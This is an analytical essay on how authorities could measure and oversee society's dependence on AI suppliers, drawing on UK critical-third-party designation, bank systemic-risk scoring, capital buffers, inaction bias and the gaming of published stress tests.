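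Models also change more often than annual records are updated. An entry for version 4.2 could be wrong within weeks, and the supplier may not announce the change. An authority could have each supplier keep a dated list of versions for customers' records to refer to, so that thousands of customers would not have to correct their own records. Customers would need a new fallback test only if the AI had taken on new work or officers had lost practice, since a new version does not by itself change what people can do without the AI.

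Suppliers may object that their customer lists and hosting arrangements are trade secrets. Banks have similar worries about disclosing their loans, but they report them because the law requires it and supervisors keep the details confidential. An authority could treat AI records the same way and publish only totals. It would need legal powers outside finance to collect the records, because a supplier has little reason to volunteer that all its customers depend on one data centre.

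Staff time is a stronger objection for small organisations. England has roughly 6,200 GP surgeries. If each spent one working day a year on its record, the work would occupy the equivalent of about 28 full-time staff, mostly people who would otherwise be helping patients. British regulators reduced the burden of incident reports by letting about 90% of the firms that only the FCA regulates use a simpler form, according to *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*.

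Exempting small organisations altogether would be a mistake, because 100 surgeries with one supplier can matter as much as a large hospital. Software suppliers could fill in the technical fields for all their customers at once, leaving each surgery to report its fallback and the date it was last tested. An authority could also test a random sample of 200 surgeries and estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share that would fail. But a random sample might easily miss the one laboratory that half the region relies on, so the authority would still need a record from every organisation of that kind.

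The most serious objection is that a complete set of records would help an attacker choose targets. The records could show which supplier served the most hospitals and which of those hospitals had no working fallback. Governments have had sensitive records stolen before, as in 2015, when the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

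An authority could reduce the danger by leaving the records with separate bodies for health, benefits and schools, and combining only the fields needed for a particular test. Replacing suppliers' names with codes would help less, because a supplier with 60% of the market would be easy to identify. The results of fallback drills need the most protection, because an attacker can often learn from press releases which model a hospital uses, but not that its staff failed last month's drill.

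## Deciding which AI providers to oversee

An authority with these records could see who relies on each AI supplier. But it could not inspect thousands of suppliers closely, so it would have to decide which ones matter most. Financial regulators make the same choice about banks with a score, and about banks' suppliers with a legal test and their own judgement.

### How regulators score banks

The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial institutions, substitutability (how hard it would be for other banks to take over a bank's services), complexity and cross-border activity. For each category, supervisors calculate a bank's share of the total for all the banks they compare. They then average the five shares.

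Suppose a bank has 3% of the total for size, 4% for links, 5% for substitutability, 2% for complexity and 6% for cross-border activity. Its average is 4%, or 400 points. Any bank with at least 130 points counts as globally systemically important. This bank is in the third of five bands, so it must hold extra equity equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The November 2025 list of globally systemically important banks had 29 banks.

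The Committee caps the substitutability share at 5% because a few banks handle so much of the world's payments and safekeeping of securities that this category would otherwise have too much influence on their scores. Such a cap would be a mistake for AI, because a company could be small, simple and purely domestic and still run the only system that a country's ambulance services know how to use.

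### How Britain chooses critical suppliers

*Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 18* (2023) set the British test for which suppliers to oversee by adding section 312L to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Treasury may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them.

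The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA usually recommend candidates for oversight. They look at concentration, then materiality, then anything else that could make a failure systemic, according to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024). Concentration includes how important the customers are, so serving ten large banks may count for more than serving a hundred small brokers.

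The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate and can act without a recommendation. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months for each case, usually including three months for the supplier to respond. Parliament does not debate or approve the decision, and the Treasury can later end a supplier's designation.

A designated supplier must map the people, technology and other companies behind its systemic services, rehearse severe scenarios, report serious incidents and prepare for a service to end. It must also share yearly self-assessments and test results with the financial firms it serves, as Kennedys' *Strengthening operational resilience* explains. Regulators can demand information, appoint outside experts to investigate, and order the supplier to start or stop doing something.

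They can also ban a rule-breaking supplier from serving financial firms, but only if they are satisfied that the ban would not threaten financial stability. Their strongest sanction is therefore hardest to use against the suppliers whose failure would matter most.

### Who is on the lists

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *Critical third parties* listed four companies that month: Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, bringing the total to nine. These five supply services such as investment software and payments technology.

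The 19 companies on the EU's November 2025 list include the same American cloud groups and Bloomberg, along with data-centre, telecoms and consulting companies. Substitutability is one of the explicit criteria in EU law. Section 312L doesn't mention it, although British regulators can consider it among the other factors.

No company on either list was designated as a developer of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models, but the Treasury designated them as cloud providers. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for major AI and cloud providers to be designated. Mondaq reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the July decision and said the government might one day need to consider specific AI firms.

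### Models sold through a cloud

The July designations may already cover some models, depending on how a bank obtains them.

| How the bank gets its model | What regulators could probably oversee |
|---|---|
| From a designated cloud company, which belongs to the same group as the developer | The cloud company's model service, if they consider it systemic |
| From a designated cloud company that resells an independent developer's model | The same service, including how the cloud company manages its reliance on the developer |
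| Directly from an independent developer that rents a designated cloud | The cloud company's services to banks, but not the developer's model service |
| By downloading a model and running it on the bank's own computers | Only the bank |

Regulators can demand information from other companies in a designated supplier's group, so they could question Google's own model developers. They have no such power over an independent developer whose model a cloud company resells, so they would have to rely on the cloud company's duty to manage risks in its supply chain. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) calls a company in that chain a "Key Nth Party Provider" if a systemic service cannot run without it.

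The Treasury names companies in law but tells each one by letter which of its services are material, so the public list does not show which of these services regulators oversee. Regulators review the material services periodically, so they could later add a cloud company's model service without a new designation.

The Bank's definition of disruption includes a fall in quality and a service that does not perform as intended. A model that silently gets worse could therefore count as disrupted, which would help with the problem Shelby raised about limits on outages.

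Regulators would still lack information if they oversaw only the cloud company. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while users may know how they will use a model but not its weaknesses. The researchers would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also make developers and intermediaries responsible for the risks they create. Microsoft, which this change would affect, helped fund the research.

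### Would a model developer qualify?

The bank categories need some translation before an authority can apply them to an AI developer.

| Category | What supervisors count for a bank | What they might count for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Its loans and other exposures | Essential work that relies on its models |
| Links | What it owes other financial institutions, and what they owe it | Products that other companies build on its models |
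| Substitutability | Its role in payments, safekeeping and raising money | Work that customers could not move elsewhere in time |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Chains of software and agents that are hard to trace |
| Cross-border activity | Its claims and debts abroad | Countries that would lose the service together |

Under the British criteria, a leading developer might well meet the concentration test, because three model suppliers account for over half of the supplier relationships in the British survey.

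Materiality is the weaker part of the case today. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a cloud failure in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms. But Breeden judged in April that firms' use of more advanced forms of AI did not yet threaten the whole system.

That could change soon. According to Mondaq, the Mills Review, an independent study for the FCA, predicts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030. Designation takes about six months, and A-Team Insight says suppliers then have 12 months to map their services. Regulators who start only once a developer is plainly critical could therefore need another year and a half to get a complete map.

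### How easily customers could switch

Switching models takes more than changing the code that connects to them, so a very popular developer may be hard to replace. The code change itself can be small. Many developers offer similar ways to connect, and a programmer may need to edit only a few lines to send questions to a different model.

Checking whether the new model does the same work is harder. It may respond differently to an old prompt, use software tools in the wrong order or refuse requests that the previous model accepted. Suppose a bank uses a model for 40 tasks, and staff check 200 of the new model's answers for each. At five minutes an answer, this takes about 670 hours, or nearly nine working days for ten people. If they find problems, they have to rewrite prompts and test again.

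The bank could do this work in advance and repeat it whenever either model changed, so that it might switch within an hour. But a tested substitute is useful only if its supplier has enough computers to serve everyone who needs it. Suppose one developer has 40% of the market and three rivals have 20% each. If the largest fails, each rival must handle two-thirds more work to replace it. If each has room for only 10% more, together they can take on 15% of the lost work. Substitutability therefore depends partly on the size of the supplier that fails, and a score that treats the two separately would not reflect this.

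Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer better protection if a developer goes bankrupt or withdraws a product, because the bank already has its own copy. The bank still needs suitable computers and people who can maintain the system. If it rents the computers from a cloud company, a cloud failure could stop the open model too. An open model may also do some tasks less well than the one it replaces.

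Widespread use of one open model would create a gap in oversight. The Treasury can designate only someone who provides services to financial firms, and a developer that only publishes a model for download arguably does not. If 50 banks downloaded the same model and it had a serious flaw, all of them would be exposed, but they would have no common supplier that regulators could order to fix it.

### The EU's other meaning of systemic risk

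The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, based mainly on what a model can do. A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train the model. The European Commission can also consider other factors, including the number of business users.

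Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they do not have to keep supplying the models. A developer could obey all of these rules and still withdraw a model that hospitals relied on.

The two approaches can therefore pick out different companies. A powerful new model could fall into the EU category before any hospital used it, while a small model that hospitals relied on might stay outside it, as Hacker and colleagues warned. An authority concerned with dependence should start with the hospitals. The AI Act's list would be more useful for finding models that could be dangerous even with few users.

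### What designation could leave undone

British financial regulators cannot designate a supplier merely because hospitals or government offices depend on it, so designation leaves out much of the dependence that a wider test would cover. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Treasury finding that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on the four cloud providers, although the Treasury's press release does not include the figure.

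Hospitals would still benefit if oversight made a shared data centre more reliable. In an outage, however, regulators might order a cloud company to restore payments before hospital records. If they gave the order to protect the financial system, the company would generally be immune from claims for damages for obeying it. The regulators must consult one another before using this power, but they have no duty to consult the health service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, included a power to designate critical suppliers in sectors such as health and energy, but someone would still have to decide which sector's services to restore first.

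Customers may also treat designation as a recommendation. A manager choosing an AI supplier may feel safer with one that regulators already watch, so designation could increase the concentration that justified it. The Treasury told MPs that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services, but some customers may assume it does, especially since designated suppliers will have more test results to show them.

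On the other hand, oversight would burden the largest suppliers but not their smaller rivals. It is too early to know which effect is stronger. The share held by the three largest cloud companies had already risen between the last two British surveys, so a further rise would not by itself show that designation had helped them.

Designation also doesn't require a supplier to hold an equivalent of a bank's capital surcharge. Money set aside in advance could keep a failing company's service running while customers moved. Suppose a developer spends £20 million a month serving its essential customers, who pay it £15 million a month and need six months to switch. A reserve of £30 million would cover the gap. The rules already require designated suppliers to prepare for the end of a service, which is part of a wind-down plan. If a developer is losing money, regulators would also need to know who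 would pay for staff and electricity after it went bankrupt.

Foreign ownership is a harder problem. All four suppliers designated in July have American parents, and a British order to continue a service might conflict with an American order to stop. British rules require only a UK address for receiving documents, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties*. The EU is stricter. Financial firms there may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation. That gives European authorities a local company to deal with, but it would not keep a model running if the American parent controlled the computers holding the only copies.

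## Why authorities hesitate to act during a boom

British regulators can order a designated cloud company to change how it works, but that power is useful only if they are willing to use it. During past credit booms, supervisors often saw danger growing and did little. Officials watching AI spread through a thriving economy would face many of the same pressures.

### Inaction bias

Inaction bias is the tendency of authorities to delay restraint because its harms are immediate and visible, while its benefits come later and go unseen. Suppose a central bank makes banks hold more equity during a boom, so a couple can't get a mortgage. The couple find out that week and can complain to their MP. If the extra equity prevents a crisis six years later, a builder keeps his job and never learns that he might have lost it. Critics may then argue that because no crisis happened, banks never needed the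 equity.

The evidence is also open to dispute. Even the credit gap gives at least as many false warnings as correct ones, so a banker can always argue that this boom is different. Bankers also have more reason to argue than anyone else, and they have trade bodies to argue for them. The people who would lose their jobs in the next crisis can't organize in the same way, because nobody knows who they are. Before the Bank of England eased its capital rules in December 2025, the trade body UK Finance claimed that the rules had led banks to build up up to £54 billion of extra capital, according to City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat*.

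Waiting can still be the right decision, since restraint means giving up benefits and better evidence may be on its way. An authority with good reasons to wait should be able to say what evidence it needs, when it expects to have it, and whether it could still act then. A health minister can answer those questions if she is postponing AI drills until a pilot scheme reports in June, but probably not if she is saying it is too early to tell, as she did two years ago.

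### A buffer that few countries raised

When regulators raise the countercyclical capital buffer in a boom, they usually give banks a year to meet the higher rate. They can cut the rate immediately in a downturn so that banks keep lending.

Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, found that only 14 of the 55 countries with rules for the countercyclical capital buffer had set it above zero by 2019, ten years after the G20 called for such buffers. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, the Bank of England could cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero, but countries already at zero had nothing to release.

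Some of those countries may have had no boom to restrain, so a rate of zero does not prove inaction bias. Edge and Liang examined how countries make the decision. Most governments now have a financial stability committee of the central bank, the finance ministry and other regulators. Of the 47 committees they studied, only 13 had a legal basis, a chair, a voting process and some power to act or to press others to act. Countries with these strong committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as countries with the weakest ones, and they were more likely to use it when credit was growing fast. This suggests that weak institutions, as well as quiet credit markets, kept some buffers at zero.

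Countries whose committees had four or more agencies were less likely to use the buffer than countries where one agency was in charge, probably because more agencies had to agree. Edge and Liang allowed for how badly the 2008 crisis had hurt each country's banks. But governments that worry more about crises may both create stronger committees and raise their buffers, so the committees may not fully explain the higher buffers. The study also does not assess whether raising the buffer was the right decision.

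Other countries have since followed Britain in keeping the buffer above zero in normal times. The Netherlands aims for 2% and Australia for 1%. Their officials can build up a buffer without having to announce that a boom has gone too far.

### Britain's capital review

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept the buffer at 2% while the Bank completed a review that lowers other requirements. Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026) reports that large banks will need about half a percentage point less Tier 1 capital in normal times, and banks that lend mainly in Britain up to 0.6 points less. These changes implement the committee's December 2025 decision to lower its benchmark for the whole banking system from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%.

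The Bank argues that more capital makes crises rarer and milder but also makes borrowing more expensive. The committee judged that British banks manage their risks better and pose less risk to the system than they did in 2015, when it set the 14% benchmark.

Sir John Vickers, who led an official commission on banking after the 2008 crisis, and the economist David Aikman saw no convincing economic case for the Bank of England's cut to bank capital requirements. Portfolio's *Hibázott a brit jegybank* (2026) reports their view that higher public debt and threats to world trade called for more capital, and that the Bank's own calculations showed hardly any economic gain from less. Vickers expected shareholders to receive the difference as dividends. The Bank replied that lower requirements would let banks lend with more confidence, and rejected its critics' claim that banks still depended on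 government support. But at the Bank's evidence-gathering event, *FPC review of UK bank capital*, some participants said that a lack of capital was not holding back lending to most sectors.

According to newmoney's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, the banks' trade body, UK Finance, proposed changes that it said could support £250 billion of new loans, and the finance minister urged regulators to be bolder. The Bank of England chose changes worth about £100 billion and refused the banks' request for a lower normal rate for the buffer. It warned that deeper cuts would put long-term growth at risk.

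The committee published its reasoning and turned down a request from a powerful industry, so this was not a simple case of inaction bias. But it eased the rules while warning that risks were rising, and the critics' point about the small expected gain is hard to answer.

The review also shows how a promise to act later can justify weaker protection now. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* explains that the committee set its 14% benchmark below other estimates of the best level partly because members intended to use the countercyclical buffer actively. Without that intention, they would have chosen a materially higher figure. A health minister who lets surgeries give up their fallback, promising to step in if dependence on AI becomes dangerous, also accepts weaker protection now, which is safe only if a later minister keeps the promise.

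### "Wait and see" on AI

Restraining AI during a productivity boom could be harder than restraining credit. The Bank of England says AI investment has supported global growth. *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Bank also warned in September that disappointment about AI's effect on productivity could hurt government bonds as well as AI shares. A finance ministry might therefore fear that slowing adoption would raise its borrowing costs. Patients would also object in a region where AI has shortened the wait to see a doctor.

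In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused financial regulators of a "wait and see" approach, partly because of the delay in designating critical third parties. Regulators had published the final rules in November 2024, but the Treasury had still not designated any companies, and the MPs could not see why. They wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026.

In her reply, Breeden listed years of work, including principles for managing model risk, regular surveys, meetings with firms and a group of outside experts. She said the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". This fairly answers the charge that the Bank has done nothing, but most of the work she listed gathers information or explains existing rules, and she did not say how much reliance on AI would justify further action. Without such a threshold, MPs cannot easily tell whether the Bank has good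 reason to wait or is showing inaction bias.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote in an article on 30 September that regulation was not "the right place to start" with AI. He expected that formal rules might emerge in time, but argued that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" should come first. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* quotes him as saying that testing and understanding AI "must accelerate", and that society must keep the capacity to govern it.

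Bailey's order of testing before regulating makes sense for a first test of dependence, since nobody yet knows where to set the hurdle. It works less well outside finance. The Bank can already demand data from banks, but a health authority might need a new law before it could make an AI supplier reveal which surgeries use its model. Some regulation would then have to come first. Testing also takes time, during which surgeries may lose the staff whose skills the test is supposed to measure.

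### What restraint would cost

An authority can restrain dependence on AI in several ways, some of which give up far more of its benefits than others. Suppose a region's 100 surgeries each saw 100 patients a week before they adopted AI, and each now sees 120. All use the same AI supplier, and without it each could see only 60. In a four-week outage, the region would lose 24,000 appointments.

| Measure (invented figures) | Appointments lost in a year without an outage | Appointments saved in a four-week outage |
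|---|---|---|
| Every surgery works without AI for two days a year, and could then see 90 patients a week in an outage | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| No supplier may serve more than half the surgeries, and the second-best product allows 118 patients a week | 5,200 | 12,000 |
| The region delays AI in surgeries for a year | 104,000 | 16,000 |

A measure is worthwhile when *p* × *S* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of an outage in a given year, *S* is the harm the measure would prevent in an outage, and *C* is the harm the measure itself causes each year. The practice days are worthwhile if a four-week outage happens more than once in ten years. If an appointment lost in a winter outage does three times as much harm as one lost on a planned practice day, the threshold falls to once in 30 years.

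The limit on suppliers is harder to justify. With two suppliers, each outage is half as large, but outages happen about twice as often, so the average loss stays the same. The limit helps only if one large outage does more harm than two small ones. A large outage probably does, because temporary typists and neighbouring surgeries can help more when only half the region is affected.

On these figures, the delay would do more harm than good. Even if an outage were certain to happen every year, the region would save 16,000 appointments in the four weeks of the outage but give up 96,000 in the other 48, six times as many.

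Harm from excessive caution is also easy to overlook. If a patient's cancer goes unnoticed because she could not get an appointment, nobody will blame the official who delayed the AI. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because patients injured by an approved medicine can sue, while those who die waiting for a useful one rarely know it exists. Authorities may therefore be too slow to deal with gradual dependence and too quick to ban an AI system after one shocking mistake.

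### When mistakes are permanent

The comparison changes if surgeries can't return to their old way of working. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will add 100,000 appointments a year for ten years, and a 20% chance that its errors will cause so many repeat visits that the region loses 150,000 useful appointments a year. A one-year trial in a few surgeries would show which is true.

| Average gain in appointments over ten years | Surgeries can go back after a year | Surgeries can never go back |
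|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI everywhere now | 770,000 | 500,000 |
| Wait a year for the trial | 720,000 | 720,000 |

Adopting AI now is better for surgeries if they can reverse the decision, because a mistake would mean only one bad year. Otherwise, waiting is much better, even though adopting now would still bring a gain on average.

Fallback capacity can therefore be a reason to adopt AI faster. In this example, being able to return to the old way of working raises the best available result by 50,000 appointments, while ten years of practice days would lose only 12,000. A minister who wants the benefits of AI soon should want the practice days too, provided they keep the old way of working available.

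Waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to learn, and a one-year trial would reveal little about skills that take ten years to fade. Delay can also do permanent harm, as it would to the patient with cancer. It is therefore easiest to defend in services where AI would help only a little and be very hard to remove, such as benefit appeals decided by a system that leaves no human officer to overrule it.

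### Making it harder to do nothing

A default rule would require action once an indicator reached a set level unless officials voted to stop it, so they would have to defend inaction rather than action. For example, if more than a quarter of a region's surgeries failed a drill, every surgery in the region would have to hold drills every three months.

Edge and Liang provide some support for firm rules. They found that strong committees made a difference to the countercyclical buffer, where officials have discretion, but not to the capital surcharge on the largest banks, where the Basel standards leave little room for choice. A firm rule may therefore work even in a country with weak institutions. But no record of past crises shows where to set the level for AI, and a bad rule would impose useless drills year after year. Officials need to be able to override the rule, provided they publish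 their reasons.

A duty to explain inaction is less risky, because nobody has to know the right level in advance. Most of the 13 strong committees could not set the buffer themselves and had to rely on recommendations or on making a regulator "comply or explain". For AI, a health authority that received a warning could have three months to act or to publish what it was waiting for and when it would decide. The authority could still publish vague reassurances, so a parliamentary committee should question the officials who wrote them.

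Edge and Liang found that countries were more likely to use the buffer when the finance ministry or a stability committee could set it than when a bank regulator did. The evidence is limited, since such bodies set the buffer directly in only six countries, but it suggests that keeping politicians out is not essential. An independent committee could take a longer view than a minister who faces an election, but politicians may make restraint easier to accept because voters can remove them. A committee on AI dependence would need to cover health, benefits and schools without giving every department a seat, because large committees did poorly. A small committee that could demand explanations from departments might work better.

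Requirements are easiest to introduce before dependence grows. A surgery that has just bought an AI system still has its secretaries, so a drill is easy to run, and the supplier has few customers to join it in lobbying against the rule. But officials would have to act on very little evidence. A law could deal with this by ending the requirement after five years unless parliament renewed it, but suppliers could then lobby against renewal, and by that time they might have many more customers on their side. It would be safer to keep the requirement in force and make officials publish a review of its costs and benefits every five years.

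## Publishing the test and the risk of gaming it

Officials who have to publish their reasons for acting or waiting must also decide how much to publish about the test. Publishing full details would let outsiders check the test, but every organisation would also know exactly what to prepare for.

### Four things to disclose

| | In a bank test | In a test of the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by 30% | The AI stops for ten working days |
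| Model | The equations that turn the recession into loan losses | The assumptions about how fast officers work and how often they make mistakes |
| Each firm's result | One bank's capital ratio at its lowest point | The agency's backlog at the end |
| Aggregate result | The combined losses of all 32 banks | The share of the country's claims that officers could decide |

A supervisor can publish any of these without the others, and can publish them before or after the test.

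One argument for openness is fairness, because a bank that has to raise capital should be able to check the calculation. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), a bank trade body's magazine, reports that Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, complained of "limited transparency", results that swung too much from year to year, and no meaningful way to appeal. Outsiders may also find mistakes that supervisors have missed. Bowman also expects openness to strengthen market discipline, in which investors charge more to lend to banks that look weak (Hintze, 2026).

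The case for keeping the model secret is that banks can use a published model to hide risk. Suppose the model assumes that every business loan would lose 6% in a recession, but restaurant loans, which pay more interest, would actually lose 12%. A bank that knows this can replace $100 million of ordinary business loans with restaurant loans. Its projected loss stays at $6 million while its true loss doubles to $12 million. If every bank does the same, they will all be exposed to the same losses, which the supervisor's model underestimates.

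Leitner and Williams's theoretical paper *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* finds that banks game the test if the regulator reveals its model, but that secrecy can make them avoid useful loans for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be better, for instance if capital shortfalls would do little damage. A doctors' surgery that didn't know what a dependence test required might likewise refuse an AI system that would help its patients.

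In *Stress Tests and Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner consider publishing the results instead. Suppose investors will lend to a bank only if they think it has at least an 80% chance of being sound. If they know that nine banks in ten are sound but not which ones, they lend to all ten, and naming the weak bank would only cut off its funding. If only seven are sound, they lend to none. A regulator could then publish a list of eight banks that includes the seven sound ones, and investors who knew how it had drawn up the list would lend to all eight. Partial disclosure can therefore help in bad times, though it can do harm in good ones. Similarly, agencies that share reserve staff might stop sharing if they learned which of them would always need the help.

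### The model that nobody updated

By 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee American mortgages, owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, set a capital requirement using a stress test that covered ten years of bad conditions. The law required that anyone with the right data be able to repeat the test, so the regulator published every equation and number in it. In all 24 quarters the rule was in force, both companies reported more capital than the test required. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

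Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The regulator had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In the older data, a borrower who had put down less than 10% of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down over 40%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what the model predicted, even when the researchers used the correct house prices.

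The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% in it, compared with almost 18% in reality. They rose slightly in the scenario's first two and a half years, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default. Frame and colleagues calculated when the test would have shown that these mortgages needed more capital than the legal minimum of 0.45%.

| Version of the test | First warning |
|---|---|
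| Original model and scenario | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
| Original model, actual fall in house prices | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Model updated every quarter, original scenario | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with extra data such as local unemployment, original scenario | Second quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with extra data, actual fall in house prices | By the third quarter of 2006 |

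The last row depends on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 could have known how prices would move, but the regulator could have updated the model at the time. Even the improved versions gave little warning before 2006, partly because the test excluded loans that the companies had not yet made. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007.

These figures measure the effect of outdated assumptions. The effect of publishing the test is harder to isolate because there was no secret version to compare it with. Frame and colleagues argue that publication discouraged updates. Any change required a public notice, comments and clearance from other agencies, and the two companies had powerful supporters in Congress, which set the regulator's budget every year. Their argument is plausible, but an underfunded regulator might have neglected a secret model too.

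The researchers also suggest, on weaker evidence, that publication let the companies take risks that the model missed. The model ignored borrowers' credit scores and whether they had documented their income, so a company trying to game it could have bought loans made to borrowers with low scores and undocumented income. But when the researchers added both factors to the model, its forecasts hardly changed, so this kind of gaming was probably a small part of the problem, at least for fixed-rate mortgages.

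Publication didn't lead to a correction either. Outsiders had the equations, but they couldn't show that the equations no longer worked without data on individual loans, which the companies did not release. A group of prominent economists had concluded that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

### Predictable results without a published model

A test can become predictable even if the supervisor keeps the model secret. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared the Federal Reserve's published results from four tests between 2009 and 2014. Among the 18 banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Bank size explains some of this, since a bank with more loans loses more in any recession.

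They also compared the two stress scenarios of 2014 and found, more surprisingly, that the harsher one was close to a scaled-up version of the milder one. Each scenario gave the paths of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so one could have hurt mortgages most and the other business loans. For Bank of America, losses in every category of loan were a little over 25% higher in the harsher scenario. On average across 30 banks, the milder scenario's loss rates explained 96% of the variation in the harsher one's.

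Predictable results suggest that supervisors and investors were no longer learning much from the test. When the results came out, share prices did not fall significantly more at banks with worse results than at other banks, although we would expect them to if the results were driving market discipline. Predictable results do not prove gaming, because a bank that keeps making the same loans should get similar results.

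### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The Federal Reserve had long been wary of publishing its models in full. Banking groups sued over this in 2024, and in October 2025 the Board voted 6–1 to propose inviting comment on its models and scenarios. American Banker reports that it released the equations, variables and coefficients at the same time. Michael Barr, the previous head of supervision, dissented. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted gaming, less cautious models and an "ossified exercise" that would give false comfort. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, he had compared full disclosure of the models to handing out the test in advance in an earlier speech.

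In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) said the final version of the first scenarios to go through public comment was substantially similar to the proposal, although it had reduced the shocks to some securities and commodities. It said the changes to the market shocks made them more consistent and plausible. The Board also froze each bank's stress capital buffer until 2027 so that it could correct the models first. Every bank still took the test, but because of the freeze the June results had no effect on requirements. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented again and called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

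On 30 September 2026 the Board adopted the final rules, again by 6–1, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* gives the details. Every year the public can comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the package to halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing their total much. Barr said the package would significantly weaken the test.

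Averaging helps banks plan, but it delays the response to new risk. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from two percentage points to four, the average is only three in the first year.

The Fannie Mae case supports Barr's concern about stagnation better than his concern about gaming. The Federal Reserve has far more staff and independence than the housing regulator had, so it may keep its models current despite the extra procedure. If bank lending changed a great deal over several years and the models hardly changed, that would be a warning sign.

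### How an organisation could game a dependence test

Danielsson's lecture *AI and Systemic Risk* (2024) lists the financial system's tendency to change in response to regulation among the basic obstacles to using AI in supervision. The benefits agency could also change its behaviour in at least three ways without lying to anyone. To pass the ten-day test, it has to decide at least 4,000 claims a day by hand.

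The agency could overstate its manual capacity by listing staff who can no longer do the work. Suppose it lists 100 officers at 50 claims a day each, but 40 of them moved to other jobs years ago and have forgotten the rules. Its capacity would appear to be 5,000 claims a day but would really be 3,000.

It could also rehearse only the outage the authority has announced. If managers know the test starts on 3 March, they can cancel leave and have all 100 officers at their desks. In an ordinary week, perhaps 70 would be available, and they would decide 3,500 claims a day, too few to pass.

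The agency could also reclassify claims. Suppose the limit of 60,000 applies only to "essential" claims, and the agency relabels 3,000 of each day's 10,000 claims as non-essential. Over ten days, 70,000 essential claims arrive and officers decide 30,000 of them. The official backlog is 40,000, well within the limit, but the 30,000 relabeled claims are also undecided, so 70,000 people are still waiting.

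If the authority published the exact contents of its drill, a hundred agencies might all practise the same kinds of claim and neglect the others. They would all pass, but they would share the same weaknesses.

AI developers have had a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks that many of them used to compare models. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The tasks came from public software projects, so training data might have included some of them even if nobody had published the benchmark.

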